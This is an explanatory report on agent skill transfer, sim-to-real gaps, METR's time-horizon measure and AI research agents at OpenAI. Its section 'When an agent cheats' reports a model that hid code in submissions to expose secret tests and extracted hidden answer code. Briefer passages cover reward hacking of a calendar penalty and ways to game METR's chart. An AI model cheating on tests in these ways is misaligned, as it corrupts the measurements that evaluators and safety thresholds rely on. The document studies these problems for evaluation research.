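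The researchers acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish this. SciWorld and AlfWorld differ by only 1.5 steps in average length, which is weak evidence that one needs more planning. Training in AlfWorld also produced the biggest gain in the training environment itself, so perhaps models lose more in other environments when they learn more in one. To check, the researchers trained in Sokoban for twice as long. The gain in Sokoban grew to 68.4 points, more than AlfWorld's, while the average loss in other environments grew only to 4.7. So the choice of training environment seems to matter, though longer training also increased the loss in other environments.

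They then tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to about half of the training attempts. Combined scores in the other environments were 5.7% to 33.4% higher than after training without the extra text, depending on the training environment. Most were still lower than before RL, so the added details mainly reduced the loss rather than preventing it. Written reasoning had a larger effect. The model trained in AlfWorld scored 30.5 in WebShop with written reasoning, while a version trained and tested without it scored 1.0, although that version had still learned AlfWorld well.

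### A simulated company and a plain computer

Surge AI's experience with Corecraft, its simulated parts shop, is more encouraging. Training there raised GLM 4.6's score on held-out shop tasks by 11.4 points, and Mehta and colleagues also found gains in four outside tests:

| Test | What the agent does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | calls one software function correctly | 91.5% | 93.5% |
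| BFCL Parallel | calls several functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | serves simulated shop customers | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | completes long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The average gain on tests outside the shop is 5.2 points, or 45% of the gain inside it. This share is much larger than Xi and colleagues found, but the model was also much larger, with 357 billion weights, and some of the outside tests closely resemble the training. For example, one is a retail test, and the agent had practised customer support. Toolathlon is better evidence of broad transfer, because its tasks include managing servers and marking coursework.

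The company that sells the environment ran this study, so it had an interest in a good result. Mehta and colleagues credit Corecraft's quality, diversity and realism, but they did not train a second copy of the model in a cruder version of the shop. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether realism helped or any practice with tools would have done as much. The Meta study gives some reason to doubt that realism was the main cause.

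Another way to reduce the problem is to give the agent the same general-purpose tools everywhere. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, put models in a basic virtual computer where they could run commands, edit files and install software. The training tasks were ordinary questions about documents stored in files, often among irrelevant ones, so the model had to explore the computer to find what it needed. The tests covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and following detailed instructions.

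A model with 4 billion parameters gained an average of 10 points across the six areas. Its mathematics score with the computer rose from 32.5% to 53.3%, but this overstates how much mathematics it learned, because before training it scored 46.0% without the computer. The untrained model had used the computer aimlessly, averaging 24 steps per task, and training cut this to 7. The score without the computer also rose, to 51.0%, so some of the improvement went beyond computer use.

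A stronger 30-billion-parameter coding model could already use a computer, so it had less to learn. It gained only 2.3 points on average, nearly all on long-document tasks. It got slightly worse at biomedicine and following instructions, although the paper describes its gains as consistent.

Cheng and colleagues also compared different kinds of training material on the 4-billion-weight model. Training on software engineering tasks raised its score on fixing real software bugs from 11.2% to 17.4%, but raised its average across the six other areas by only 0.2 points. Training on mathematics raised its average across the five other areas by 5.9 points. This is only one small model, but the result is evidence against assuming that practice in code repositories, the most common kind of agent environment, automatically makes a model better at everything else.

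### From a simulation to real use

An agent that transfers well between simulations may still struggle in the real world. Roboticists have long called this the sim-to-real gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the idea to language-model agents and define the gap as

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

where π is the agent's way of choosing actions, ψ_s is its score in simulation and ψ_r is its score on the same measure in real use. If an agent completes 80% of tasks in simulation and 60% in reality, the gap is 20 points. The paper divides the causes into four parts, which are easy to see in an agent that schedules meetings:

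- Observation is what the agent sees. A training task might give a calendar's exact identifier, while a real user writes "the design team's calendar".
- Action is what the agent can do. Training might offer one tool for moving a meeting, while an office system offers three with similar names.
- Transition is how the system responds. A real calendar service may time out or send back half a record.
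- Reward is what counts as success. A grader might check only that the meeting exists, while the user also cares about delay and cost.

Turing built Calendar Gym, a simulated environment for calendar management. According to Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026), the agent has more than 25 tools and can't see other people's private calendars. Programs check the outcome in a database, such as whether Alice now has permission to edit Bob's project calendar. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that agents succeeded about 90% of the time when tasks named calendars by their identifiers, but only about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language.

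The 50-point difference shows how much performance can depend on one convenience that real users won't provide. It doesn't measure the gap between simulation and reality, because both figures come from the simulation. The foundation reports Turing's figures without naming the model, and a newer model may do better. An agent can also learn to look up the right calendar if its training tasks require it.

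Calendar Gym also shows how the reward can go wrong. One of Turing's sample scoring functions subtracts 0.1 whenever the agent creates a new event, to discourage needless ones. But some requests need a new event, and an agent trained on this score might learn to alter an existing meeting instead.

Language can also cause an observation gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when requests came in Chinese instead of English, and the open model Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese when the software accepted only English.

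In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 as an agent on 165 airline and shopping tasks, with either 451 people or 31 models playing the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Simulated customers tended to be polite and to supply every detail at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users than with people, but mainly because those models played the role badly.

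The automatic grader also disagreed with the customers. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. The customers' judgments are imperfect, since they couldn't see whether the agent broke a company rule and were acting out a script. Even so, training on this grader would often reinforce conversations that left customers dissatisfied. The retail test on which Corecraft's agent improved by 7.4 points is a successor to this one and also uses simulated customers, so it is unknown how much of that gain would carry over to real shoppers.

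Developers can narrow the gap by adding typing errors, confusing tools or random failures to the simulation, but this helps only with problems they think of. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that synthetic environments still offer a limited range of situations and that agents can overfit to patterns in those environments.

### Does training create skills or bring them out?

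Researchers also disagree about whether RL can create new skills or only makes a language model more reliable at using what it learned from the enormous amount of text it read beforehand. If RL only improves reliability, transfer would depend mostly on what the model learned from that text. If RL can create new skills, training in more environments could take agents well beyond it.

Researchers try to settle this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With n recorded attempts at a problem, of which c are correct, the standard estimate is

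pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Researchers then average over all the problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when both were given enough attempts, sometimes hundreds.

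RL can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose the original model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 independent attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly makes existing solutions more likely and can narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

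*ProRL* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, replied that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task. Its researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, with measures to keep it from settling too early on a few methods. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the original failed however many attempts it had. The model improved most where the original was weakest. On some mathematics tests that the original already handled well, pass@k at large k stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

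Later experiments used invented tasks so that researchers could control exactly what a model had seen. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, then used RL to train it to combine them in pairs. The model could then handle longer combinations it had never practised. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL extended what a model could do when the tasks were just beyond its existing ability and earlier training had taught it the basic skills. These results suggest that both sides are partly right, because RL can teach a model to combine skills in new ways, but the model must already have those skills.

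The pass@k test can also overstate a model's ability when k is large, because the model may guess the right answer. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand, but this doesn't remove the problem. Lucky guesses matter much less in agent tasks, where dozens of actions have to fit together.

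For those tasks, the line between creating a skill and bringing out an existing one is also less clear. If a model gets each step of a 30-step task right half the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will finish about once in a billion attempts. If training raises its success rate per step to 95%, it will finish about 21% of the time. The model could already do each step, but in practice completing the task is a new ability. Corecraft's results on Toolathlon are consistent with growing reliability. The number of tasks solved in all three test runs nearly doubled, from 10 to 19, while the number solved at least once rose from 32 to 38. Three runs are far too few to show which tasks the original model could have solved given hundreds of attempts.

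How reliably a model uses a skill often matters more for risk than where the skill came from, especially when people would notice a failed attempt and prevent another. The dispute over the skill's origin is more relevant to testing, because if a skill is already present but rarely appears, a few attempts may miss it, and a modest amount of further training could bring it out quickly.

### From small models to the largest ones

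Most of these studies used models with 1.5 billion to 30 billion weights, because researchers can afford to train them repeatedly and can control what the models practise. The results show that large gains in one environment can come with small gains, or losses, in another. They also show specific ways transfer can fail, such as when a model relies on being given a list of valid actions.

These studies don't show how much transfer to expect in the most capable models available. Larger models start with more knowledge and train in far more environments, and either difference could increase transfer. Xi and colleagues found nearly the same average result for models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, but that range is too narrow to project to models hundreds of times larger. Corecraft's better result at 357 billion weights could be due to the model's size or to easier outside tests. No study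 here ran the same experiment on both a small and a very large model, so the two effects can't be separated.

A small gain after training can also mean that a model already had the skill, as with Cheng and colleagues' coding model. Frontier models show some transfer, including security skills that grew out of coding ability, and unwanted behaviour can also spread between tasks. Outsiders can't easily confirm such transfer while training environments stay private. A company could help by reserving a few environments that none of its teams or suppliers train on, and publishing its models' scores on them before and after each major round of RL.

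## Long tasks and the time-horizon measure

The transfer studies mostly used short tasks. In the Meta study, no attempt lasted more than 50 steps. Arguments about loss of control depend on agents carrying out plans with many stages, so it matters how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures this with the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

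### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Making a trading-strategy testing program 30 times faster without breaking any of its functions takes eight hours.

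Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the length is 4 hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

Next, each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, the pass mark was roughly the score a person achieves.

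The last step fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task of length t. The fit uses the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Similar tasks get less weight in the fit, so a family of 16 counts as much as four separate tasks.

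Suppose that h is 16 hours and β is 0.6. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, the number of times the task length must halve. So the 80% horizon is 16 / 2^2.31, or only about 3.2 hours. The same curve gives these success rates:

| Task length | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
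| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Someone who needs reliable work should therefore expect it only on tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon, while an attacker who can tolerate several failures may get useful results on tasks well beyond it.

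METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* clarifies that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent takes to do them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could share the work.

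An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% time horizon. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours; it then estimated the model's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts therefore help less than they would if every attempt were independent.

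### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, reached 110 minutes. Across 12 leading models from this period, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.4 each year.

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, generally because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or agents could easily cheat on them. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The table gives METR's estimates on this set. The last row is a slightly later result that *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes from METR's website.

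| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

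In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The first five rows predate it.

The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. For models released since 2024, the estimate was 89 days. Much of the change came from lower time-horizon estimates for GPT-4 and higher ones for GPT-5. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The estimated doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

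METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days), or growing about tenfold a year. This rate is between the two that METR estimated in January, so the fast growth of recent years has continued without clearly speeding up further.

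The growth of RL may partly explain the faster growth in time horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the January figures, linked the two through rising spending on RL and predicted that time horizons would grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that did not work. o1 failed that way only twice, even though its failures were on harder tasks. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. Recovering from mistakes is part of long-horizon planning, so the rising horizon across these earlier models reflects more than better knowledge of programming.

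### Is each doubling an equal step?

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Fithian let the data determine the shape of this relationship instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. On METR's chart, the step from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours because both are tenfold increases, but the first adds less difficulty for AI models.

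A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with only a modest improvement. Most of the range where task length makes little difference to difficulty lies between the horizons of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart probably exaggerates the progress between them. This effect does not explain the growth since then, because models have been moving through a range where longer tasks are harder for them.

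The human timings are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, every horizon could be 2.3 times too high or too low if the timings were systematically wrong by about as much as one person typically differs from another. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

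The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as they should have, the formula would double every t and every h. A model with a true horizon of 2 hours would appear to have one of 4 hours, and its 4-hour successor would appear to have one of 8 hours, but the time between doublings would stay the same. An error that affects only long tasks is more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, their times would be too short for a fair comparison, and the chart would understate growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

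### Running out of hard tasks

A task set measures a model's time horizon well only if it includes tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. As models improve, they start to complete nearly every task, which researchers call saturation, and few failures remain from which to estimate the horizon.

Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to this point. Its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so METR couldn't tell whether the model had barely improved on its predecessor or moved far ahead. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, stressed that the group meant its warnings about noise literally. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, but the technology news site The Decoder pointed out that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. Since May 2026, METR has warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

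Human completion times were also least reliable for the long tasks. In January, METR had timed people successfully on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26, partly because one attempt can take days of an expert's time and may still fail.

In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) showed that the longest time-horizon estimates had become fragile. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks, which made its fitted curve shallower. A METR researcher changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered data showed strictly better performance, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could drop more steeply. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

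The researcher also estimated that 80% of individual human timings were within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, since some may come from people who were unusually slow. A rough correction would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Capping task lengths at eight hours instead lowered the horizons by 10% to 15%. These corrections are all smaller than the uncertainty about which tasks belong in the set.

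The November update added longer tasks, which should help with saturation. But longer tasks are harder to time, so some of the uncertainty moves from the models' results to the human completion times.

### When an agent cheats

In June 2026, before those tasks were available, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the existing set. The model had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some cases, the model hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

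METR's result depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what the model could do.

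Counting cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, but it may have cheated just because it was easier. Counting them as successes credits the model with engineering it never did. Leaving them out avoids both problems, but it left METR with no results for several of the most informative long tasks.

The small number of long tasks makes the effect larger. In the earlier illustration, a model completed half of its 16-hour tasks. If counting cheats as successes raised that to 75%, and the slope stayed at 0.6, the horizon would rise from 16 hours to about 57. With five such tasks and six runs at each, which is METR's current practice, seven or eight changed results would be enough to cause that increase.

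METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, and people then review the flagged runs. This process may miss some cases, and an undetected cheat counts as a success. The wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats. A measured time horizon therefore depends on the model's ability, its willingness to follow the rules, and the tester's skill at catching cheating.

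METR had to rely on other evidence to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI could review the report before publication under a confidentiality agreement, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The same test runs could put a model above or below a capability threshold based on time horizon, depending on how the testers treated cheating. This is a problem for any safety rule that uses such a threshold to decide when a developer must take stated safety measures.

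### How METR's tasks differ from ordinary work

In METR's eight-hour task about trading software, a program checks the result, nobody else changes the code, and a failed experiment wastes only time. By contrast, a programmer speeding up a company's payment system has colleagues who keep changing the code and customers who depend on the service, and a mistake could lose money that nobody can recover. The programmer may also have to find out what "fast enough" means and persuade someone to pay for new servers.

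Kwa and colleagues listed these differences themselves. A program can score every task, which excludes many tasks that require judgement. None involves working with or against other agents. Few penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these and other faults leave the chart with almost no value as evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or become dangerous.

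Witkin argues partly from METR's own data. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes or a resource is limited. On the messier half of the tasks, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result, because those tasks are closer to real work.

METR found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. If that pattern holds, messiness delays a capability without preventing it. For example, if models' horizon on messy work is a quarter of their horizon on tidy work and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach today's horizon on tidy work in about 7 months.

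The comparison can't show how agents perform when no program can score the task, because even the messier half consists of tasks that a program can score. METR acknowledges on its website that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work than when automatic tests score it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, contrasts Mythos Preview's horizon of about 4 hours at 80% success with a horizon of minutes on everyday tasks inside OpenAI and Google.

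The people METR timed also lacked the project knowledge of those who would normally do the work, like a new employee or a freelancer. When METR used real problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained that code, and the models' performance matched the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied generally, a 40-hour horizon, or a week of work, would correspond to about 2 to 8 hours for someone who knows the project. The sample was small, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

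Witkin also objects to how METR found and paid the people it timed. Many came from its employees' professional network, and the main part of the set had only about three successful timings per task. METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, but it also paid bonuses for quick success. Slow work across all tasks would inflate every horizon without changing the doubling time, so this criticism matters much more for the length of the horizons than for the trend.

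Another possibility is that models had seen the answers. Witkin matched 35 families of tasks in the original set to public records and found that 11 contained tasks with public solutions, while in another 10 the tasks themselves were public. In the newer set, only about 15% of individual tasks have public instructions and solutions, according to METR's March note. When METR removed these, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

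Witkin's criticisms are a good reason not to treat the time horizon as a direct forecast of which jobs AI can do, but they don't show that the measure is nearly meaningless. A rise from seconds to days on the same general kind of work reflects a very large improvement, even if the number of hours is several times too high or too low.

### How closely the tests resemble training

METR's tasks share most of their features with the tasks companies use for RL. They are self-contained, run in a computer environment that software can reset, and have results that a program can check. They also come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, where companies have the most training material. METR chose these features to make its tests fair and repeatable, whereas companies need them for RL.

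A developer could exploit the resemblance without seeing a private test. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR had published a description of each task in its main collection, and that some important ranges of task length contained very few tasks. The range between 2 and 4 hours had only six, most of them cybersecurity contests. The paper suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six because Anthropic may have avoided training a potentially dangerous skill. If so, training on similar contests would raise the measured horizon.

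Companies train agents on code because customers pay for it, and the same training improves the agents' scores on METR's tasks, even if nobody is trying to raise them. The fall in Opus 4.6's horizon is a small example. It came almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems in which the agent had to make something run faster or score higher. METR found no reason to doubt those results and noted that the model was unusually good at optimisation in general, but strength in this one kind of task accounted for several hours of its horizon.

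By the standard of the three verdicts, companies have trained long-horizon planning directly for software work that has a clear test of success. The rising time horizon is good evidence that this training works on much longer tasks than it did two years ago. It is weaker evidence that the planning transfers to other kinds of work, because the test tasks are new examples of the kind the models trained on. In Xi and colleagues' study, testing only in the online shop would not have shown how little the models gained elsewhere.

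METR has found exponential growth in other fields too, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Its November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, on which models remained weaker than people. A single horizon therefore can't measure every skill in the risk argument. The measure is more relevant to cyberattacks because, like the tasks used in training and testing, they are long technical tasks with a clear sign of success. A week-long horizon on software tasks is only indirect evidence that a model could carry out a plan that depends on winning people's trust over several months.

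## Real research work and tasks without a quick check

Long software tasks matter for AI risk partly because AI research is largely software work. If AI systems help build their successors, each new model can arrive sooner, leaving people less time to check the previous one. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. How far it goes depends partly on whether skills learned on tasks that can be checked quickly are also useful in research, where a result can take weeks to judge.

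OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on the company's own use of agents, divides AI research into six phases, following a scheme from Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Some of this work can be checked quickly, such as whether a change makes a data-preparation program run faster. But a researcher may have to choose which of ten ideas deserves a month of computing time, and may not learn whether the choice was right until the company has trained a large model. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers used agents more in every category of work, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced.

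### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers now depend heavily on agents. According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), the median researcher's daily use of agents, at the prices customers pay, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to about $2,400 by October.

OpenAI has also estimated how often the agents do what researchers ask. In September it used another AI agent to review past sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the original agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and it plotted a success rate only when it had at least 50 sessions from at least 50 people.

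These tasks came from people doing their jobs, whereas benchmark designers choose tasks that a program can score. Excluding uncertain outcomes reintroduces some of that selection, because tasks with clear results are more likely to stay in the data. The classifier can also be wrong, especially if an agent reports success convincingly.

The November report covers a longer period, from March to October, during which the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The success rate would rise even with the same model if they learned to keep hopeless tasks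 for themselves, but the figures would understate the improvement if they started delegating harder tasks.

It is also unclear how much of this work the agents did alone. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the November figures include assisted successes and people still help as often, the unaided rate on the longer tasks would be below 18%. News reports such as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, however, describe the October successes as work done without human help. TechRadar also reports that some tasks that look finished contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

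OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates fit that definition if the emphasis is on human direction. A human intern who finished a third of half-day tasks, often with help, would need a lot of supervision, but a researcher can run many copies of an agent at once. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had run at least four agents at the same time, and over a tenth had run at least 16, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

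### Which research tasks agents do well

Success varies widely with the kind of work. The table combines the rates that OpenAI highlights with two more that iXBT reports.

| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

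How quickly work can be checked does not fully explain how well agents do it. They did worst at code such as serving systems, even though a team can test whether a serving system returns the right output and how fast it does so. TechRadar's broader categories show a similar pattern for August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Task length probably explains part of the difference, since answering a question usually takes less time than changing a large system. The standard may also differ, because a vague but plausible answer can satisfy the person who asked, while one serious fault makes a serving system fail. Code inside a company also has to fit with other code that colleagues keep changing, unlike the code in METR's tasks. The rates therefore don't show that agents' judgement in communication is better than their programming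 skill.

The 29% result for building environments matters for how fast training can scale, because training needs a constant supply of new tasks. If agents became reliable at making these tasks, they would remove one of the main costs of training their successors. They currently fail at most such requests, which is consistent with the high share of broken tasks in automatically generated web environments.

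### Ideas and research judgement

OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the central ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers working on pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from text) credited people with all of the ideas, though agents had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pre-training researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

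An improvement to training that also works in a large model would show skill in AI development, and the suggested change comes close to that. But these are a few people's recollections, and a person was there to recognise that the suggestion was good. Several researchers said that agents lack "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions, and produce poor work that needs checking before anyone scales it up. One pre-training researcher expected people to keep their advantage for now but had no confidence that it would last.

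METR's November update tested judgement more directly. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is realistic research work, because a good evaluation has to measure something important, resist cheating and be hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones, and no program can check all three.

Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The two results are compatible if the bar marks a minimum standard of competence, because a competent design may still not be one that a busy research group would want to use. On this reading, models have improved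 a good deal in a year, but not yet enough to design an evaluation METR finds useful. These ratings are much coarser than a time horizon, so they can't support an estimate of how soon models will do better.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reviewing any research, including research on training language models, also involves telling a good argument from a merely fluent one. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Someone qualified has to read each answer, which makes progress slow to measure and the tasks hard to train on.

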